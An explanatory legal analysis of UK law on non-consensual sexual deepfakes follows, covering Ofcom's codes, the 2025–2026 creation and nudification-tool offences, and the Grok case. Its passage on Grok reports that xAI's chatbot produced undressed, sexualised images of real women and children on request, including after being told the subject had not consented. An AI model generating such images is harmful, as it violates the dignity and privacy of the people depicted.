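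On 9 September 2025 Kira gave oral evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee about measures Ofcom proposed to add to its codes. The other witnesses were Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, and Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, which compiles databases of known child sexual abuse images. Kira's answers in the transcript, the committee's *Online Safety Act* (2025), do not deal with deepfakes.

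One proposal was that platforms should keep potentially illegal posts out of recommendation feeds before checking them. Kira welcomed this kind of demotion but thought it missed the main problem, which is that recommender systems promote whatever keeps people engaged, and much of that is lawful. The committee's main example was the riots that followed the killing of three girls in Southport in July 2024. Unfounded claims about the attacker's nationality and background had spread widely online. Sending false information is an offence only if the sender knows it is false and intends it to cause more than trivial harm. Kira pointed out that many people shared these claims because they believed them.

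Her objection is much weaker for NCIDs, because sharing one without consent is already a crime. If Ofcom applied the measure to intimate images, a platform would keep a suspected NCID out of people's feeds while a moderator reviewed it. That might have slowed the spread of the Taylor Swift images.

### The safe harbour as a ceiling

Kira's evidence to the Lords about the safe harbour is more directly relevant to deepfakes. Viscount Colville asked her about a gap she had identified between the scale of possible harm and the measures platforms have to take. She replied that platforms may choose their own way of protecting users, but only following Ofcom's codes carries no legal risk. Most companies will therefore do what the codes list. In her view, the codes largely describe what the biggest platforms already do, so those platforms can comply without changing much and have no legal incentive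 to look for new risks. She said the codes ought to raise the minimum but work as "a ceiling". When Colville asked what could be done about this, she did not suggest a specific change.

Sexton told the Communications and Digital Committee that hash matching works in the same way whatever an image shows, once experts have assessed the image and added its fingerprint to a database. The Revenge Porn Helpline already had its own process for assessing intimate images, and by 2024 Meta had used hash matching to remove the deepfake of an American public figure. But at the time of the hearing Ofcom was still consulting on whether to require it for intimate images, including deepfakes, according to the law firm Linklaters in *The Online Safety Act 2023*. A platform could follow the existing codes, and so be in the safe harbour, without checking uploads against a database of known NCIDs.

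In this case the codes were behind the best current practice, a worse situation than Kira described. They can improve, and in 2026 Ofcom was telling providers to prepare for hash matching of intimate images, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. But the safe harbour gives a platform little legal reason to act before Ofcom finishes each round of consultation.

Hash matching also finds only copies and near-copies of images already in a database, so it misses new NCIDs, which a nudification tool can produce in seconds. Smaller sites may escape the requirement. Some thresholds in Ofcom's proposals were set at more than 700,000 monthly UK users, and Sexton objected that a site where people traded child abuse images could avoid a measure by having 600,000. A small site for sexual deepfakes could avoid it in the same way.

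Keenan was more worried about platforms removing too much. Referring to Kira's work on the Bypass Strategy, he said the codes almost invite platforms to exclude lawful speech to avoid difficult questions of criminal law. He thought this might be fine for a consumer product that people expect to be safe, but was concerned because these services are now the main forum for public debate. When Colville asked whether platforms were suppressing lawful speech, Keenan said it depended on the starting point, and mentioned lawful content that people can now see only after verifying their age. Those checks come from the Act's child protection rules, so they are not evidence that platforms have adopted the Bypass Strategy.

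Kira worried that platforms would do too little, while Keenan worried that they would remove too much. Both can be right about the same company, because a broad rule costs almost nothing to write and a well-staffed reporting system is expensive. A platform could adopt Kira's wording on intimate images, remove lawful nudes with a crude filter, and still take no action on a victim's report for three weeks. X took no action for that long on the researchers' test reports in 2024.

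## New laws on making deepfakes and the Grok case, 2025 to 2026

### The dispute over criminalising creation

When Kira wrote her essay in 2024, the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, had advised against making it a crime to create an intimate image without consent if the maker neither shared it nor threatened to. In its 2022 report on intimate image abuse, the Commission accepted that this was wrong but doubted that it did enough harm to justify an offence, since the person shown might never learn of the image. It also expected the police to find such an offence hard to investigate.

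McGlynn and Toparlak disagreed, arguing that creating a sexual deepfake can cause harm even if it is never shared. A woman who discovers a deepfake of herself, they argued, experiences the file as a threat because its maker could post it at any moment or a hacker could steal it. They rejected the objection that the law would punish sexual fantasy, because a fantasy leaves no file to share. They also compared creating a deepfake to voyeurism, which most jurisdictions punish even if the voyeur never shares a recording.

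The comparison with voyeurism is inexact, because a voyeur sees something real that the victim kept private, while the maker of a deepfake learns nothing about her body. McGlynn and Toparlak think the wrong is that one person decides how another will appear sexually, which doesn't depend on the image being accurate or on the victim finding out. Someone who thinks the criminal law should deal only with harm that a victim feels will still side with the Law Commission on cases where the victim never finds out.

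McGlynn and Toparlak also thought a creation offence would strengthen platform regulation. It would make clear that sites and apps for sexual deepfakes have no lawful purpose, so payment companies and search engines would find it harder to justify supporting them. The images would also count as illegal material, which regulators have more power over.

This would have added little in England for images that people post on social media, because sharing them was already a crime. It adds more where a platform has its own image generator. The Online Safety Act requires user-to-user services to manage the risk that people will use them to commit priority offences. If creating an NCID is a priority offence, the platform has to manage the risk from its generator as well as from posts.

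Kira also welcomed criminalisation, but she thought individual liability was not enough by itself. The record of the existing offences supports her view. Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, calls conviction rates for intimate image abuse "woefully low" and wants mandatory training for police and prosecutors. Making a deepfake alone at a computer will probably be harder to prosecute than posting one publicly.

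### The new offence

Parliament sided with McGlynn and Toparlak. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without their consent, unless the maker reasonably believed the person had consented. A purported intimate image looks like a photograph or film of the person in an intimate state but isn't one. The prosecution doesn't have to prove a motive, and a defendant can argue they had a reasonable excuse. Asking someone else to create such an image is a separate offence.

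The offence doesn't cover possession, so someone who keeps an unsolicited deepfake has not broken this law. It also doesn't cover obvious drawings, and it may not cover images of women in bikinis, because the definition of an intimate state mentions underwear but not swimwear. The offence applies to the person who makes or requests the image, so it doesn't directly address the company whose software produced it.

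The Act became law in the summer of 2025, but the government did not bring the offence into force until 6 February 2026. The law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, says the controversy over Grok prompted the government to act after critics had accused it of delaying.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. In late 2025 reports emerged that people were using it to undress women and children in photographs, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Grok had its own account on X, so a user could reply to a woman's photo asking Grok to alter it, and the altered picture would appear publicly underneath. One company therefore provided both the tool for making the images and the platform for sharing them, which are usually separate parts of what Kira calls the deepfake stack.

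The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (2026) says that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images. This figure matches an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group classified a sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result to the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted over eleven days. "Sexualised" is a broader category than "intimate" in English law, and the group did not establish how many of the images showed real people who hadn't consented. The number of NCIDs was therefore probably well below 3 million, but nobody has a good figure for it.

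Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026. X first restricted the Grok account's image generation to paying subscribers. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of these images, protected people from them and taken them down quickly. On 15 January Ofcom welcomed X's statement that it had put measures in place to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images, but kept the investigation open.

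On the day the investigation opened, the technology secretary announced that creating and requesting these images would become priority offences, according to the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. Parliament provided for this in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April. The change was apparently not yet in force in early June, when the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) described it as still to come.

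On 3 February Ofcom explained why it could not investigate the illegal images people made with the standalone Grok service, which xAI runs separately from X. A chatbot is outside the Act if it talks to one person at a time, doesn't search the internet and can't generate pornography. One that can generate pornography has to check users' ages, but this only protects children from seeing the images and doesn't protect the woman in them. Kira thought in 2024 that the Act's definitions probably excluded generative AI tools, and she was largely right about private use of a chatbot.

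On 17 February, Ofcom announced an audit of Grok in which its researchers would use their own accounts and devices during February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation. Reuters also found that Grok still generated sexualised images when users said that the person shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). That article, published in October, doesn't say when Reuters ran the tests, so they are evidence that X's measures were incomplete at some point, but not that they were still incomplete in October.

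On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that it had found some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the part about X's duties concerning children without making a finding. By early December, almost eleven months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, the step before a final decision.

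If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a service. But a victim in January needed the image taken down that day, which the investigation couldn't do.

### Kira's proposals and the UK measures of 2026

Several measures from 2026 resemble what Kira had proposed two years earlier.

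| What Kira wanted in 2024 | Closest UK measure | Legal position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A legal duty on firms that develop or supply the tools | An offence of making or supplying nudification tools | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Legal coverage of generative AI, which she thought the Online Safety Act lacked | A power for ministers to extend the Act to AI services | Enacted in April 2026, but needs regulations to take effect |
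| Priority channels for victims' reports | A duty to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Better enforcement by platforms | Hash matching in Ofcom's codes | Ofcom expected services to be ready by 30 September 2026 |

The resemblance doesn't show that she influenced them. Hanson and Levitt attribute the ban on nudification tools to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and to an amendment from Baroness Bertin. The End Violence Against Women Coalition credits the campaign for the creation offence to McGlynn, the group #NotYourPorn, the magazine Glamour UK and a survivor known as Jodie.

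**Nudification tools.** Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing", which can be a program, a file or an online service, for use as a generator of purported intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant was supplying it for that use. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, one year more than the maximum for the most serious offence of sharing an intimate image. A director who consents to a company's offence is also guilty.

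Suppliers have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make images without consent. This is close to Kira's idea of safety by design. It could also avoid a problem with the ban she calls for on all intimate deepfakes, which would include consensual ones. The offence covers tools for making any purported intimate image, but a company that serves consenting adults has a defence if it proves it checked for consent properly.

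The offence is also narrower than Kira's duty. A reasonable person could easily tell what ClothOff is for. The purpose of a general image generator is harder to establish, because its developer can say that it supplies the product for making birthday cards and film storyboards. That answer would be less convincing if the developer knew people were using the product to undress women and left the feature on. Kira wanted developers of generative AI in general to have rules and enforce them, whereas this offence leaves a court to decide afterwards whether a particular developer broke the law.

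Operators abroad are also difficult to prosecute. The Act extends the offence to acts committed overseas by UK nationals and companies, but many operators of these tools are neither. If a foreign operator sells to customers in England, prosecutors may be able to argue that part of the offence took place there, but they would still have to identify the operator and bring them to court. Enforcement is also at an early stage. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which introduces guidance for the police, is dated 15 October, more than three months after the offence came into force.

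**AI chatbots.** The same Act lets ministers bring AI services under the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI to commit priority offences. In a second letter, Hanson and Levitt say that services which draw only on their underlying model and have no sharing features are unregulated, and that the new power is meant to cover them. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, the power applies to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, and companies could face penalties of up to 10 percent of global revenue.

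This power could come closest to what Kira proposed, because a regulator could require safeguards before anyone had committed a crime. But it imposes no duty on chatbot companies until ministers make regulations. Those will determine whether companies must test their models, block certain requests or only respond to complaints.

The Crime and Policing Act gives services 48 hours from receiving a valid report to act on an intimate image. User-to-user services must take it down, and search services must stop people finding it. Osborne Clarke adds that ministers can appoint "trusted flaggers" to make reports and can set up a register of intimate images that services would have to block. A company commits a crime if it fails to comply after a formal order from Ofcom. In the audit by Qiwei and colleagues, X acted only on the reports that invoked copyright law, so a statutory deadline could make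 a large difference.

A victim still has to find the image before reporting it, but hash matching helps platforms detect later copies. In May 2026, Ofcom announced in its *Statement* (2026) that its codes would recommend the technique for intimate images on certain services. A minister laid the change before Parliament on 1 June and told members that services would need perceptual hash matching or an equivalent (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A perceptual hash stays similar when someone crops or compresses a picture, so the software can recognise a slightly altered copy. On 9 September, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme and told platforms to have hash matching in place by the end of the month or prove that their existing systems worked.

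For the platforms it covers, the measure closes the gap in the safe harbour that existed when Kira spoke to the Lords in 2025. It doesn't address her wider complaint that platforms have no reason to go beyond the codes.

### Data protection

A victim can also use data protection law, which does not require proof that anyone committed a sexual offence. A picture of a recognisable person is personal data, and a convincing fake usually is too, because people will think it shows her. She can ask a company to erase the image or object to its use of her data, and complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, if it refuses. She can also sue for compensation, including for distress.

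These rights are much less useful against the person who made the image. The law exempts purely personal or household activity, which may cover someone who makes a deepfake at home and keeps it. Sharing it publicly would not normally be exempt, but the victim may not know who shared it. The ICO can fine a company but cannot award her compensation. She would have to sue for that, and the company may have no office or assets in Britain.

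Data protection law has an important advantage with AI companies because it applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a user-to-user service. On 3 February 2026, the day Ofcom said it couldn't investigate illegal images made with standalone Grok, the ICO opened an investigation into X and xAI. Ofcom says the ICO's investigation covers how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The question about safeguards is similar to the one Kira wanted AI companies to have to answer by law, although the ICO would be asking it under rules written to protect personal data.

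### The EU and the United States

The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise creating or altering sexual images of someone without consent and then making them public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. States have until June 2027 to comply. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish such images, including deepfakes, and sets a 48-hour removal rule for platforms. Neither law requires punishing someone who makes a deepfake but shows it to nobody, so England's law now goes further against individual makers.

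The EU has moved closer to Kira's position on companies. A package of amendments called the digital omnibus added to the EU's AI Act a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The deal negotiators reached in May 2026 gave companies until 2 December to comply. The ban is meant to stop systems from producing these images, whereas the labels that Kira had found inadequate only mark an image as fake.

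### Models that anyone can download

All these measures work best when a company runs the tool and can change it, but Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell showed in 2025 that much deepfake-making happens without such a company. They analysed the descriptions and other metadata of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share AI models, and found about 35,000 variants designed to reproduce a particular person. Almost all were of women, and together they had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Some depicted global celebrities, and others Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

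Many of the variants used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on file for a large image model instead of retraining the whole model. Training can take only 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. The user then runs the add-on with a model already on their machine.

The study counted models and downloads, but someone who downloads a model may make no images with it or thousands. Many descriptions indicated that the variant was for sexual images, though a variant that reproduces an actress's face can also make non-sexual images of her. Under the new UK offence, an uploader whose description advertises nudes would probably fail the reasonable person test. An uploader who offers only a likeness, knowing that users will combine it with a separate model trained on pornography, has a better chance of escaping conviction, even though the offence also covers things that "facilitate"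 the creation of intimate images.

Under the Crime and Policing Act, a site that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know the file was a generator of intimate images and removes it promptly on finding out. Sites therefore have a reason to act on reports, but little reason to search their own collections. Generators of child sexual abuse images are illegal to possess, but the Act allows someone who has already downloaded a model for making sexual images of an adult to keep it. They break the law on creation only when they use it to make an image without that person's consent.
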